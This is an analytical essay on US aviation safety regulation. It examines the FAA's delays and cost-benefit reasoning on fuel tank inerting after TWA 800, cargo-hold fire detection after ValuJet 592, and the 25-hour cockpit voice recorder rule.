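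Tests also showed that metal debris or corrosion in the gaps of the fuel gauge's probes lowered the voltage needed for a spark to a level that a short circuit elsewhere might supply. The 747's original approval had assumed that no voltage available on the aircraft could make the gauge spark, which was true of a clean tank. In 1998 and 1999 the FAA ordered airlines to shield and separate the gauge wiring on older 747s and 737s.

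In May 2001 the FAA extended this work to about 7,000 US-registered aircraft with Special Federal Aviation Regulation 88 (SFAR 88). Manufacturers had 18 months to review their entire fuel tank systems and write the inspection and maintenance instructions needed to prevent ignition. Accompanying rules required new designs to minimise flammable vapour or to survive its ignition, but existing aircraft could keep flying with heated tanks containing flammable vapour.

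Work on flammability had been slower. The FAA asked for comments on the NTSB's recommendations in April 1997, decided that it needed more information, and set up an advisory committee group in January 1998. In its report that July, the group recommended that tanks on new designs be flammable for less than 7 per cent of operating time and that the FAA keep studying whether inerting tanks with ground equipment could be cost-effective. The FAA then commissioned a cost study and, in July 2000, asked the committee for a second report that also covered existing aircraft.

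In 2001 a Thai Airways Boeing 737 exploded on the ground in Bangkok, killing one person. As in the Manila and TWA explosions, the outside temperature was above 80°F (27°C), the centre tank was empty or nearly so, and investigators could not identify the ignition source.

New ignition sources kept appearing after manufacturers had completed their SFAR 88 reviews. On the Airbus A320, a badly fitted screw could fall into a fuel pump's electrical windings. A Boeing 777 flew for more than 30 days with a hole between its centre tank and the wheel well, where hot brakes could have ignited the vapour. One new pump, designed to the strictest version of the ignition standard, failed during testing and produced an arc. A 727's wing tank exploded in Bangalore in 2006 after mechanics had fitted sleeves meant to prevent arcing. Early findings suggested that the sleeves had worn out too soon. The FAA concluded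 that it would probably never find and remove every ignition source.

### How inerting became cheaper

Military aircraft already used inerting in 1996, with a traditional limit of 9 per cent oxygen in the tank, compared with 21 per cent in ordinary air. But military systems have to cope with enemy fire, so the equipment is large. In 1997 the FAA began testing how much oxygen must be present for an electrical fault or lightning, rather than enemy fire, to ignite jet fuel vapour. At sea level the vapour did not ignite at 12 per cent oxygen or less. The limit rises above 10,000 feet, reaching 14.5 per cent at 40,000 feet.

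The difference between 9 and 12 per cent matters a good deal for the size of the equipment. If pure nitrogen flows into a tank and mixes evenly with the air there, the amount needed to bring the oxygen down from 21 per cent to c per cent is:

nitrogen needed = tank volume × ln(21 / c)

This comes to 0.85 times the tank's volume for a 9 per cent limit and 0.56 times, about a third less, for a 12 per cent limit. The saving is larger in practice because airborne equipment does not produce pure nitrogen. It passes compressed air from the engines through modules that remove much of the oxygen. Many other industries already used such modules.

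Several commenters thought the 12 per cent oxygen limit was too high. The airline American Trans Air pointed out that the chemical industry aims for 5 per cent. Airbus and others quoted an FAA research report that called for further experiments. The FAA replied that those experiments concerned oxygen levels above the limit. It also cited tests at the China Lake naval weapons centre, in which 12 per cent oxygen prevented ignition even when the testers fired incendiary rounds. Those rounds carry far more energy than any fault on an airliner. The FAA's answer seems good, at least for the hazard the rule was meant to address.

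The FAA's prototype flew on an Airbus A320 in 2003, and on 17 February 2004 the agency announced it would propose a requirement for new and existing aircraft. It approved a Boeing system for the 747-400 in August 2005 and one for newer 737s in December 2006. By 2008 a retrofit kit for a 737 or A320 cost about $77,000 and weighed 84 pounds. The FAA described the technology as "vastly cheaper than originally thought".

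The FAA published its proposed rule in November 2005 and the final rule on 21 July 2008. If a centre tank is flammable for more than 7 per cent of the time on average, the manufacturer must develop a way to reduce this to 3 per cent. On warm days the 3 per cent limit also applies separately to time on the ground and time in the climb. Manufacturers may use methods other than nitrogen, such as cooling the fuel or filling the tank with foam that stops an explosion from spreading.

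Manufacturers had two years to develop the modifications. Airlines had to fit them to half of their affected passenger aircraft within six years and to the rest within nine, by September 2017. They could also comply by moving an aircraft to cargo service.

### The 2008 cost-benefit analysis

No law exempted this rule from the cost-benefit test, as one had exempted the collision-avoidance rule of 1989. The FAA estimated the benefits for 2008 to 2042 roughly as follows:

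1. Without any new measures, one heated centre tank would explode for every 100 million flight hours. The affected passenger aircraft would fly 364 million hours, so there would be 3.64 explosions.
2. SFAR 88 would prevent half of them, leaving 1.82.
3. Aircraft with inerting would fly 303 million of the 364 million hours, or 83 per cent. The rule would therefore prevent about 1.5 explosions.
4. Four-fifths of explosions would happen in flight, with an average of 142 deaths, and the rest on the ground, with 14. At $5.5 million per life, and including the aircraft and other direct losses, an average explosion would cost $696 million.
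5. Each explosion would also frighten people away from flying for a few months, at a cost to the industry of $292 million.

At a combined loss of $988 million each, 1.5 explosions would cost about $1.5 billion. Most of these losses would have occurred many years later, so at a discount rate of 7 per cent, preventing them was worth only $657 million in 2008.

The present value of the costs was $1,012 million. Retrofits accounted for about $436 million, equipment on new passenger aircraft for $539 million, and equipment on new cargo aircraft for $37 million. About half of the cost for passenger aircraft came after installation, from extra fuel, maintenance and replacement modules. The counted benefits were $355 million less than the costs, a return of about 65 cents for each dollar spent.

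Even the $657 million may be too high. The estimate of 1.5 explosions prevented seems to assume that inerting always works, although the FAA put its effectiveness at 95 per cent. About $251 million of the benefits came from avoiding a fall in air travel (step 5), which the FAA estimated from a study of airlines in Taiwan. Airlines do lose money when people stop flying after a crash, but those people can spend it on something else, so it is not all a loss to society.

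The FAA repeated the calculation with different values per life and different assumptions about how many explosions SFAR 88 would prevent. The table shows the present value of the resulting benefits, in millions of dollars.

| Discount rate | Explosions prevented by SFAR 88 | $3 million per life | $5.5 million per life | $8 million per life | Cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 25% | 704 | 989 | 1,242 | 1,012 |
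| 7% | 50% | 469 | 657 | 828 | 1,012 |
| 7% | 75% | 235 | 330 | 414 | 1,012 |
| 3% | 25% | 1,263 | 1,658 | 2,151 | 1,509 |
| 3% | 50% | 842 | 1,141 | 1,434 | 1,509 |
| 3% | 75% | 421 | 517 | 717 | 1,509 |

The benefits exceed the costs in only three of the 18 combinations, all of which assume that SFAR 88 would prevent 25 per cent of explosions. Under the FAA's preferred assumption that it would prevent 50 per cent, and with a 7 per cent discount rate, the rule would break even only if a life were valued at between $10 million and $11 million in 2007 dollars.

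The FAA nevertheless determined that the benefits justified the costs. Executive Order 12866 uses the word "justify" and does not require the quantified benefits to exceed the costs. The agency argued that an average is a poor guide to rare disasters, because there could be no explosions, one or several, and preventing a single bad one early enough would pay for the whole programme. The final rule gives the simulated chance that benefits would exceed costs as 26 per cent in one passage and 23 per cent in another.

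That point about uncertainty is fair, but it also means the rule had roughly a three in four chance of costing more than it saved. The FAA gave an example in which preventing a single in-flight explosion with 190 people on board by 2012 would cover the rule's entire cost. Airlines did not have to modify any existing aircraft until 2014, so the rule might well not have prevented that explosion.

The agency also called future explosions "virtually certain". If explosions happen at random, an average of 3.64 implies a 97 per cent chance of at least one. Once SFAR 88 has halved the average, the chance falls to 84 per cent, and there is a 22 per cent chance that the inerting rule would have no explosion to prevent.

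The better argument was that the total left out some losses. Investigators would need time to tell a fuel tank explosion from a bomb, and in the meantime the public and the government might react as if terrorists had attacked. The FAA considered these losses too speculative to include in its main estimate. It finally justified the rule on policy grounds, because a practical remedy now existed for a catastrophic risk and the agency thought using it was the right choice.

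The order in which the FAA acted also affected the result. Because SFAR 88 came first, the analysis credited it with preventing half of the explosions. Without SFAR 88, the same inerting equipment would have had benefits of about $1.3 billion and would have passed the cost-benefit test. The FAA still had good reason to start with ignition sources, because it could order repairs to worn wiring at once, while no light inerting system was yet available.

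### The airlines' and Airbus's objections

Most of the dispute over the proposed rule was about the first two steps of the calculation. In 2005 the FAA had assumed one explosion per 60 million flight hours. Airlines wanted one per 140 million, because there had been three explosions in about 430 million hours. Boeing suggested one per 100 million, arguing that the safety measures taken after TWA 800 had already improved the more recent record. The FAA accepted Boeing's figure. Three explosions are too few for a precise estimate. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for three events in 430 million hours runs from about one per 50 million to one per 700 million.

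The effectiveness of SFAR 88 mattered even more. The Air Transport Association, which represented US airlines, said that SFAR 88 would prevent 90 per cent of explosions, and Airbus said 75 to 90 per cent. At 90 per cent, the benefits of inerting would have been only about $130 million. The FAA replied that the association had submitted no data, that Sandia National Laboratories had found 50 per cent reasonable, and that new ignition sources kept appearing. These new sources were good evidence that SFAR 88 was imperfect, but they did not show that it was 50 per cent effective, since nobody knew how many sources it had removed or how many of the remaining ones would ever have caused an explosion.

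Airbus also argued that the ignition measures in SFAR 88 already brought fuel tanks to the standard for other critical systems, one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. This again depended on the disputed question of how many explosions SFAR 88 would prevent. If the rate without it was one explosion per 100 million hours, SFAR 88 would have to prevent 90 per cent of them to meet the standard. If it prevented half, the rate would still be five times too high.

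No Airbus had suffered one of these explosions, and the company thought its newer designs deserved a lower risk estimate. The FAA pointed out that both manufacturers' aircraft had air-conditioning equipment under the centre tank, gauge wiring that ran alongside high-energy cables, and electric pumps from the same suppliers. Airbus aircraft had also flown far fewer hours, so their clean record was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. The FAA had the better case on this point, particularly after the discovery of the loose-screw problem on the A320.

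Airbus objected that the system tested on the A320 in 2003 was "laboratory demonstration equipment". This objection became much weaker once similar systems were certified on two Boeing models, and by March 2007 Airbus was developing its own system. Its complaint about cost was better founded. Airbus said the FAA had underestimated the cost for Airbus aircraft by a factor of two to three, and the FAA raised its estimates by a factor of 1.6. Cathay Pacific, citing European figures, put an Airbus retrofit at between $600,000 and about $1 million, while the FAA's initial figures ran from $110,000 to $250,000. The FAA based these on a kit that United Airlines and two equipment makers had developed, for which prototypes and prices existed.

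Other commenters worried that nitrogen would suffocate maintenance workers. They cited the advisory committee's second inerting report, from 2002, which estimated that 24 to 81 workers could die between 2005 and 2020. The FAA's figures imply that the rule would save roughly 175 lives by 2042, so deaths on that scale would have offset much of the benefit. The agency replied that workers already had to ventilate tanks, test the oxygen and wear respirators before going in, and that the estimate drew on unrelated accidents, including one in which a nursing home had connected nitrogen to its oxygen supply. The FAA was right to doubt the estimate, but it then counted no deaths at all, because it reasoned that any would result from breaking existing workplace rules, even though it based much of its case for inerting on the fact that maintenance workers make mistakes.

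### Cargo aircraft and Europe

The FAA did not require retrofits on cargo aircraft. Cargo airlines said they flew mostly at night, when it is cooler, made fewer flights and seldom ran the air conditioning before take-off. The NTSB and the pilots' unions objected that cargo aircraft use airports in densely populated areas. The Coalition of Airline Pilots Associations added that the value of a pilot's life should not depend on what the aircraft was carrying.

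Pilots' lives count the same as passengers' in the cost-benefit test, but a cargo aircraft carries only about two people. The FAA estimated that retrofitting cargo aircraft would cost about $110 million and prevent 0.064 explosions. That is one-tenth of a death on board, or about $1 billion per life saved. On the same basis, retrofitting passenger aircraft cost about $5 million per life. The cargo estimate leaves out people on the ground, but it would take a great many deaths there to close the gap.

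The FAA required inerting on new cargo aircraft and called this cost-effective, but its own table lists a cost of $37 million and benefits of less than $1 million. Its other reasons included wanting one design standard for all large aircraft, since owners can change how they use an aircraft. The FAA also prohibited airlines from switching off or removing inerting equipment when they converted a passenger aircraft to carry cargo.

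The European Aviation Safety Agency was more hesitant than the FAA about existing aircraft. It had taken part in the advisory groups, its impact assessment favoured inerting on newly built aircraft with highly flammable tanks, and it planned to propose a requirement for new designs. But it had joined Airbus and several airlines in calling the FAA's rule premature. When the FAA issued the final rule, the agency had not decided to require retrofits and had commissioned another study. The FAA went ahead alone, arguing that existing aircraft were about as likely to explode as new ones.

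### Neglect or a wait for technology?

The argument that the FAA neglected the danger is strongest for the years before TWA 800. By the summer of 1990, the Avianca and Manila explosions had shown that a centre tank could explode without a known defect in the aircraft, and military aircraft already used inerting. The FAA still kept to a policy that depended on finding every ignition source. It is doubtful that a retrofit rule would have passed a cost-benefit test then, because the equipment was heavier and the Department of Transportation valued a life at $2.5 million in 1993. But the FAA could have begun its oxygen tests in 1990, since they required no new invention, and it did not begin them until 1997, after 230 people had died on TWA 800.

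From 1997 to early 2004, the FAA was mostly waiting for technology it was helping to develop. Requiring retrofits of military-style systems in 1998 would have cost much more, and the rule might have failed in White House review or in court. In the meantime, the FAA's directives and SFAR 88 gave passengers some protection by removing hazards.

The FAA could have done more about heat, however. The 2008 rule gave airlines an extra year to finish their retrofits if they used cooled air from the airport's supply, where available, while aircraft stood at the gate in warm weather. This keeps the centre tank cooler and needs no nitrogen equipment, so the FAA could have required it years earlier at airports that had the supply. It would have helped mainly on the ground and early in the climb, which is when the Manila, TWA and Bangkok explosions happened.

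The last stage, from the announcement in February 2004 to the final rule, took 53 months, which is within the usual range of 39 months to five years for a rule that meets no setbacks. But the FAA issued the final rule 26 months after the comment period closed in May 2006, ten months over the limit set by Congress. It used some of that time to correct its estimates of the accident rate and costs, and the rule still did not pass a cost-benefit test.

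The twelve-year wait after the crash was therefore mostly reasonable, though some of the delay was avoidable. The charge of tombstone regulation better fits the six years before the crash, when the FAA knew that these tanks could explode but had not begun the research that later made a remedy affordable.

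## Cargo-hold fires: a hazard known before the ValuJet crash of 1996

By 1996, fire detection and extinguishing systems were already standard in the cargo holds of larger airliners, while fuel tank inerting still needed years of research. The NTSB recommended these systems for all sealed holds in 1988, but the FAA rejected the recommendation in 1993, mainly because of the cost. On 11 May 1996, ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in Florida after a fire in its hold, killing all 110 people on board.

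### The design of sealed holds

The FAA sorts cargo holds into classes by how the aircraft and crew can deal with a fire. A Class C hold has detectors that alert the pilots and a built-in system, usually filled with halon gas, that suppresses the fire until they can land. A Class D hold needed neither. Its designers relied on a fire-resistant liner and very little ventilation, so that a fire would use up the oxygen and die down before doing harm. *FAA Proposes New Rules on Cargo Compartment Fire Detection and Suppression* (Constantine Sarkos, 1996) states that Class C holds were generally found on larger aircraft such as the Boeing 747, and Class D holds on smaller, older ones such as the Boeing 737 and the DC-9.

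The FAA's *Revised Standards for Cargo or Baggage Compartments in Transport Category Airplanes* (1998), the rule that eventually abolished Class D, explains the flaw in the idea. Regulators required detectors when they defined the class in 1952 but soon dropped the requirement. At the time, holds seldom exceeded 200 cubic feet and mostly carried baggage. Manufacturers later built Class D holds of up to 1,630 cubic feet. A hold that large, or one that is only partly full, can contain enough air for a fire to burn through the liner, after which outside air feeds the fire without limit.

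Some cargo contains oxidisers, which are chemicals that supply oxygen to a fire. Hydrogen peroxide is a common one. If an oxidiser leaks and its packaging catches fire, sealing the hold makes little difference because the oxidiser still supplies oxygen.

By the early 1980s, strong evidence showed that Class D cargo holds could fail to contain fires. In August 1980 a fire started in the hold of a Saudi Arabian Airlines Lockheed L-1011 near Riyadh. The pilots landed safely, but nobody opened a door until about 23 minutes after they shut down the engines, and all 301 people on board died. The NTSB then asked the FAA to check whether Class D holds really contained fires. FAA researchers reported in 1983 that the rules did not ensure that hold liners would withstand a realistic fire.

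The FAA responded to the Saudi fire in 1986 by adopting a tougher test for liners and limiting Class D holds on new designs to 1,000 cubic feet. It rejected the NTSB's request for detectors, but the NTSB still graded the FAA's response to its original recommendation as acceptable.

### The Nashville fire and the FAA's refusal

On 3 February 1988, American Airlines Flight 132 was approaching Nashville when a flight attendant reported smoke in the cabin. The floor above one hold had become hot and soft, and the attendants moved passengers away from it. The captain doubted the report because equipment on the aircraft had given off fumes on an earlier flight, and he did not declare an emergency. All 126 people got out after landing. Twelve needed treatment for smoke inhalation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988).

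The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1988), a letter to the FAA dated 24 October, traced a fire in a Class D cargo hold to a drum of textile chemicals. A shipper had packed five gallons of hydrogen peroxide solution and 25 pounds of another chemical mixture in the drum without declaring either as hazardous. The peroxide leaked and started the fire. The heat melted part of an aluminium support and reached control cables and floor beams. The pilots had no detector to locate the fire and no means of suppressing it.

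The NTSB asked the FAA to require detectors in all Class D holds (recommendation A-88-122) and extinguishing systems (A-88-123). In January 1989 the FAA replied that it was considering both for holds larger than 200 cubic feet. *In-Flight Fire and Impact with Terrain* (1997), the NTSB's report on the ValuJet crash, summarises the FAA's final reply of 10 August 1993, which said that the equipment would cost more than $350 million and did not meet the cost-benefit criteria of the executive order then in force. The FAA added that the rule would not give occupants "a significant degree of protection" from the severe fire caused by an illegal shipment of powerful oxidisers. It ended the project, and in October the NTSB classified the response as unacceptable.

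The second reason was partly valid, since halon cannot stop an oxidiser from giving off oxygen, but it was an odd reason to leave the pilots without a warning. The FAA also said that oxidisers were safe in the air if shippers packed, declared and separated them properly. The Nashville shipper had not done so, and the NTSB's letter described another undeclared shipment of hydrogen peroxide, which cargo handlers had found leaking in Seattle in 1986. The FAA knew that shippers sometimes broke the rules by mistake, but its policy still depended on their compliance.

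### ValuJet Flight 592

The cargo that destroyed Flight 592 came from other aircraft. ValuJet had bought three used airliners and sent them to SabreTech, a maintenance company in Miami. Most of the chemical oxygen generators on two of them were past their 12-year service life, and ValuJet told SabreTech to replace all the generators on both.

An oxygen generator is a steel cylinder that supplies oxygen to passengers' masks if the cabin loses pressure. Pulling on a mask removes a pin, and a spring-loaded hammer then strikes a small explosive cap. This heats a core of sodium chlorate, which breaks down into salt and oxygen. The outside of the cylinder typically reaches 450 to 500°F (230 to 260°C). One of the larger generators on Flight 592 could produce at least 62 litres of oxygen, about as much as in 10 cubic feet of air. An unused generator can still produce heat and oxygen after its expiry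 date.

The maintenance manual required mechanics to fit a safety cap over the firing mechanism of any unused generator and to set the generator off before disposing of it. ValuJet's work card, which mechanics followed step by step, included the cap but omitted the manual's step on storage and disposal. The generators at SabreTech had no safety caps or hazard labels, and they had the wrong parts tags. The shipping ticket described the five boxes as "Oxy Cannisters" and "Empty". ValuJet's policy was not to carry hazardous materials, but when its ramp agent showed the ticket to the first officer, the two did not discuss the description. Another agent loaded the boxes into the forward Class D hold, along with three wheels and tyres.

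Controllers cleared the flight for take-off shortly after 2:03 p.m. At 2:10 the cockpit recorder picked up an unidentified sound, and within half a minute people were shouting "fire". The aircraft hit the Everglades less than four minutes after the sound.

The NTSB named three probable causes: SabreTech's failure to prepare and identify the generators properly, ValuJet's failure to supervise its contractor, and the FAA's failure to require smoke detection and fire suppression in Class D holds. It also criticised the FAA for weak supervision of both companies and an inadequate response to earlier oxygen generator fires. The board concluded, in findings republished by the FAA (2022), that Flight 592 "would likely not have crashed" if the FAA had required the equipment recommended in 1988.

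That conclusion depends more on the detectors than on the halon. In a test with similar generators, the temperature reached 3,000 degrees in 10 minutes, according to the Deseret News' *Fire alarms could have saved ValuJet Flight 592, report says*. The NTSB accepted that a suppression system might not have put out such an intense fire, but thought it would have slowed the spread. If the fire had started before take-off, a warning would probably have kept the aircraft on the ground. If it started just after take-off, a warning could have given the pilots about six more minutes, which might have been enough to return to Miami.

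The conclusion also depends on how quickly the FAA would have acted. If it had started on a rule in October 1988 and finished in the optimal 39 months, a three-year compliance period would have ended in January 1995. If the rule had taken five years, the deadline would have been October 1996, five months after the crash. Even a final rule issued on the day of the refusal in August 1993 would have given airlines until August 1996 to comply. Airlines would have converted many aircraft before the deadline, but not necessarily the one that crashed.

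### The 1998 rule

After the crash, the government dealt first with the oxygen generators. On 24 May 1996 the Research and Special Programs Administration, a sister agency of the FAA that regulated hazardous cargo, temporarily banned them as cargo on passenger aircraft. It made the ban permanent that December.

The FAA announced on 14 November 1996 that it would propose requiring detection and suppression after all, because a newly completed analysis had shown that this was possible. According to the FAA (1997), the Air Transport Association promised in December 1996 that its members would voluntarily install detectors, and extended the promise to suppression systems in May 1997.

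The FAA published its proposal in June 1997 and the final rule on 17 February 1998, only 15 months after the announcement. The rule eliminated Class D from new designs and gave airlines until March 2001 to convert existing aircraft. Passenger aircraft had to meet the Class C standards. Cargo aircraft could instead have detectors and a way to shut off the ventilation. NTSB chairman Jim Hall suggested that three years was too long, according to the Los Angeles Times (1997), while the Air Transport Association wanted five. The FAA refused to shorten the period because airlines would have had to take aircraft out of service just for the conversion, and the rule would no longer have been cost-effective.

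None of this required new technology. As the FAA itself pointed out, the Class C standards had existed for 51 years.

### Which number changed?

The FAA estimated in 1998 that converting about 3,300 aircraft would cost $294 million over their remaining lives, or $193 million at present value. This included diversions caused by false alarms, which it expected to be about 500 times as common as fires. It calculated the benefits as follows:

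1. There had been 19 fires in Class C and D holds worldwide in 20 years, or 0.085 per million departures.
2. Of the 1,411 people involved, 523 had died, or 37 per cent.
3. The FAA applied these rates to the future flights of the affected aircraft and valued each death prevented at $2.7 million.

The result was $461 million, or $230 million at present value, so the rule passed the cost-benefit test.

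The estimated cost had fallen since 1993, when the FAA put it at more than $350 million. But in its account of the 1993 letter, the NTSB did not specify whether that figure was a present value or how many aircraft it covered, and gave no figure for the benefits, so it is impossible to tell how much of the reversal came from cheaper equipment. Some of the reduction may also have come from the FAA adjusting its estimates for equipment the airlines had already agreed to install.

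The accident record had also changed. All 523 deaths came from three fires: the Saudi fire (301 deaths), a 1983 fire on a Gulf Air Boeing 737 that investigators attributed to an incendiary device (112), and the ValuJet fire (110). The table shows roughly how much each number mattered, assuming that the benefits are proportional to the number of fires multiplied by the share of people killed.

| Change to the 1998 analysis | Benefits, present value ($ million) | Costs, present value ($ million) |
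|---|---|---|
| None | 230 | 193 |
| Life valued at $2.5 million, as in 1993 | 213 | 193 |
| ValuJet left out | about 187 | 193 |
| Saudi and Gulf Air fires left out | about 61 | 193 |
| 1993 cost, if it was a present value | 230 | more than 350 |

Without the ValuJet deaths, the rule would have narrowly failed the test even at the lower cost. If the FAA had counted only US accidents in 1993, it would have had no deaths to include. In 1998 it defended counting the foreign fires because their causes could also occur in the United States. That was sensible, but both fires had happened by 1983, nearly ten years before its refusal.

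The benefits were also uncertain because the FAA treated Class C equipment as completely effective, although the Saudi aircraft had a working smoke detector and the NTSB doubted that suppression could have extinguished the ValuJet fire. The FAA knew of at least four fires in Class C holds in the previous decade, none of them fatal. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because only four of the 16 in-flight fires in Class D holds had caused casualties or substantial damage. Even if Class C holds were no safer, there would be about a one in three chance that none of four fires would do serious harm.

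On the other hand, the estimate left out a growing hazard. Manufacturers had replaced the non-flammable propellants in aerosol cans with propane and butane, and FAA tests showed that a can bursting in a burning suitcase could explode and breach the liner. The FAA's report on those tests appears, from its number, to date from 1989, four years before the refusal. The $6 million gap is small compared with such an omission. The FAA later adopted the inerting rule despite a gap of $355 million, so a $6 million gap would not have forced it to refuse this one.

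### Wing icing and the Boeing 757

Safety rules for other hazards were also delayed in these years. The Los Angeles Times' *Why Does It Always Take a Crash--or Two?*, an editorial from December 1994, gave two other examples, one of which was icing. In 1982 an Air Florida Boeing 737 with ice on its wings crashed on take-off in Washington, D.C., and 78 people died. The government did not toughen its icing procedures until 1992, after 23 more icing-related accidents. The editorial does not state how many of these the new procedures would have prevented, and ice that forms before take-off needs different precautions from ice that forms in flight.

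The second example is the turbulence that aircraft leave behind them. Experts warned the FAA that small planes were following Boeing 757s too closely and recommended longer minimum distances. The agency delayed because it feared the economic effects, and increased the distances only after two fatal crashes. This looks worse for the FAA than the icing case because the remedy required no new equipment. The FAA runs air traffic control and could have told its controllers to leave more space, although airports would then have handled fewer flights.

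### The duty to promote aviation

Critics blamed decisions like the 757 delay on the FAA's dual mandate. The agency had a legal duty to promote civil aviation as well as regulate its safety, and critics thought this made it too protective of airlines' finances. In *FAA Recommendations*, a column written after the ValuJet crash, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader complained that the Secretary of Transportation and the head of the FAA had gone on television almost immediately to declare the airline safe. He noted that the FAA now agreed it should give up the promotional role. Congress removed the duty later in 1996.

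Neither Nader nor the Los Angeles Times showed that the FAA's duty to promote aviation had delayed a particular rule. Reassuring the public about ValuJet may have been promotion, but it does not explain why the FAA refused the cargo-hold rule in 1993. The newspaper also blamed the requirement for lengthy cost-benefit analysis and the lack of an effective system for identifying hazards, but it gave no way to tell how much each cause contributed. The cost-benefit test would have applied to the cargo-hold rule even without the duty to promote aviation. Removing the duty did not make later rules quick either. The inerting rule came twelve years after the TWA 800 crash, and the FAA was free of the duty for nearly all of that time.

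## NTSB recommendations and the FAA's response: the case of cockpit voice recorders

By 2003 the NTSB had issued more than 12,100 recommendations, including the two on cargo holds that the FAA turned down in 1993. By the board's count, the agencies and companies that received them had carried out almost 82 per cent. In 2018 the board asked the FAA to require cockpit voice recorders that keep 25 hours of sound instead of two. No fatal crash prompted the request, so it is a useful test of the claim that the FAA acts only after deaths. The FAA agreed, but took more than seven years to issue the rule.

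### How a recommendation works

The NTSB can make a recommendation at any point in an investigation, or after a wider study of a hazard. If it thinks a similar accident could happen soon, it marks the recommendation urgent and typically expects action within a year. In 2025 it issued 131 recommendations across all forms of transport, 14 of them urgent, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*.

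*49 USC 1135* requires the Secretary of Transportation to reply in writing to an NTSB recommendation within 90 days. The Secretary must state whether the Department intends to adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and must give a timetable for anything it accepts and reasons for anything it refuses. The Department's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) shortens the limit to 30 days for urgent recommendations and requires the FAA and its sister agencies to send regular updates on those still open. The 90-day limit applies only to the written reply, so the FAA can answer on time and still take ten years to make the change.

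The board then grades the answer, and changes the grade as things develop. Only a vote of its members can close a recommendation. These are the main grades, as the NTSB defined them in 2008:

| Grade | When the board gives it |
|---|---|
| Open, await response | The recipient has not yet replied |
| Open, acceptable response | The recipient plans to do what the board asked |
| Open, acceptable alternate response | The recipient plans something else that would achieve the same aim |
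| Open, unacceptable response | The recipient disagrees or is too slow, and the board wants it to think again |
| Closed, acceptable action | The recipient has done what the board asked |
| Closed, acceptable alternate action | The recipient has achieved the aim in another way |
| Closed, unacceptable action | The recipient still disagrees, and the board sees no point in arguing further |
| Closed, reconsidered | The recipient has persuaded the board to accept its refusal |
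| Closed, no longer applicable | Events have removed the need for the change |

A closed recommendation has therefore not necessarily been carried out. The board also does no formal studies of the costs and benefits of its recommendations, so a grade reflects how far the recipient complied, not whether the change was worth making.

### The Most Wanted List

From 1990 the NTSB also published a Most Wanted List of the changes it thought most pressing. The list had no legal force and served only to publicize them. The NTSB's *Most Wanted List Archive* gives the number of highlighted improvements as 422.

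The NTSB retired its Most Wanted List at the end of 2023 (NTSB, 2023). Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, said that the list had worked well "especially in the days before social media" but that the board could campaign more nimbly without it. About a year after the last edition came out, the Flight Safety Foundation reported that the board had closed eight of the associated recommendations, none of them about aviation. Nineteen aviation recommendations were still open, and the board had graded the response to seven of them unacceptable. That is a poor result, but the board presumably chose many of the items because it had already failed to get them adopted through ordinary letters.

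### Why two hours was too short

A cockpit voice recorder picks up the pilots' conversation, radio calls, alarms and other sounds such as engine noise. The first ones, in 1966, kept 30 minutes of audio. Later models kept two hours, then recorded over the oldest audio.

A serious crash usually cuts the power, which stops the recorder and preserves the last two hours of audio. After a lesser event the aircraft still has power, and the recorder keeps recording over the evidence unless the crew switch it off. The two-hour limit therefore did the most harm to investigations of precursor events, which are nonfatal incidents that show how people could be killed.

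On 7 July 2017 an Air Canada Airbus A320 approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the parallel runway. It descended to 100 feet and flew over airliners waiting on the taxiway before climbing away. By the time the airline's officials understood how serious the event was, the cockpit voice recorder had overwritten the audio from the approach. Investigators could not hear what the pilots had said to each other, or judge from their voices how tired or busy they were.

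The FAA's final rule, *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), lists 17 such losses between 2002 and mid-2018. The events involved include engine fires, turbulence encounters, a bird strike and a loss of pitch control during take-off from Austin in 2013.

A 25-hour recorder would not have saved all of these recordings. Investigators learned of the San Francisco incident after 46 hours and the Austin incident after four days. Recorders run only while the aircraft has power, so 25 hours of sound can cover more than a day. That might have been just enough to preserve the San Francisco recording, but an airliner in regular service would probably have recorded over the Austin one by the fourth day.

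### From the recommendation to the rule

The European Union acted before the NTSB made its request. In December 2015 it required 25-hour recorders on aircraft of more than 27,000 kg (about 60,000 pounds) built from January 2021 onward. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body that sets standards for international flights, adopted a matching standard in 2016.

The NTSB issued recommendation A-18-030 on 10 October 2018, citing the San Francisco incident. It wanted 25-hour recorders on all new aircraft that had to carry a recorder, including those below the European weight limit. The FAA published a proposed rule on 4 December 2023, more than five years later. In that time, overwritten recordings hampered at least 14 more NTSB investigations.

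On 5 January 2024, a month after the proposal, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 near Portland, Oregon. Eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries. The aircraft landed safely, but its two-hour cockpit voice recorder then overwrote the sound of the emergency, so investigators lost evidence of how the crew had coped. The NTSB still found that the panel blew out because four bolts that should have held it were missing when the airline received the aircraft.

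Congress stepped in that May with the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024. It required 25-hour recorders on new airliners from May 2025 and, unlike the FAA's proposal, on existing ones too, within six years. The FAA's final rule followed on 2 February 2026. Together, the Act and the rule set these dates for aircraft that must carry a voice recorder:

| Aircraft | 25-hour recorder required |
|---|---|
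| Airline aircraft, and other large aircraft designed for airlines with 30 or more seats | If built from 16 May 2025 |
| Other aircraft of 27,000 kg or more, with 29 seats or fewer | If built from 2 February 2027 |
| Lighter aircraft in private, corporate or charter use | If built from 2 February 2029 |
| Existing airliners | By 16 May 2030 |

As of October 2026, the requirement for new airliners is in force, but the later stages have yet to take effect. In August, the FAA's *InFO 26013* (2026) reminded operators of the next deadline. Most existing airliners can still fly with two-hour recorders, which leaves their recordings at risk for several more years. *FAA Issues New Guidance to Prevent CVR Data Loss* (Godlewski, 2026) reported that the loss of the Alaska Airlines recording prompted the FAA to issue a safety alert in July on how to preserve recordings after an accident.

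### Objections from manufacturers, pilots and the NTSB

Business jet makers wanted more time, because many of their models were below the European weight limit and still used two-hour recorders. Bombardier told the FAA that including these lighter models "presents a big challenge", according to FlightGlobal's *US FAA finalises 25h CVR mandate with later deadline for smaller aircraft* (2026). The FAA kept them in the rule but gave their makers three years instead of the one year it had proposed.

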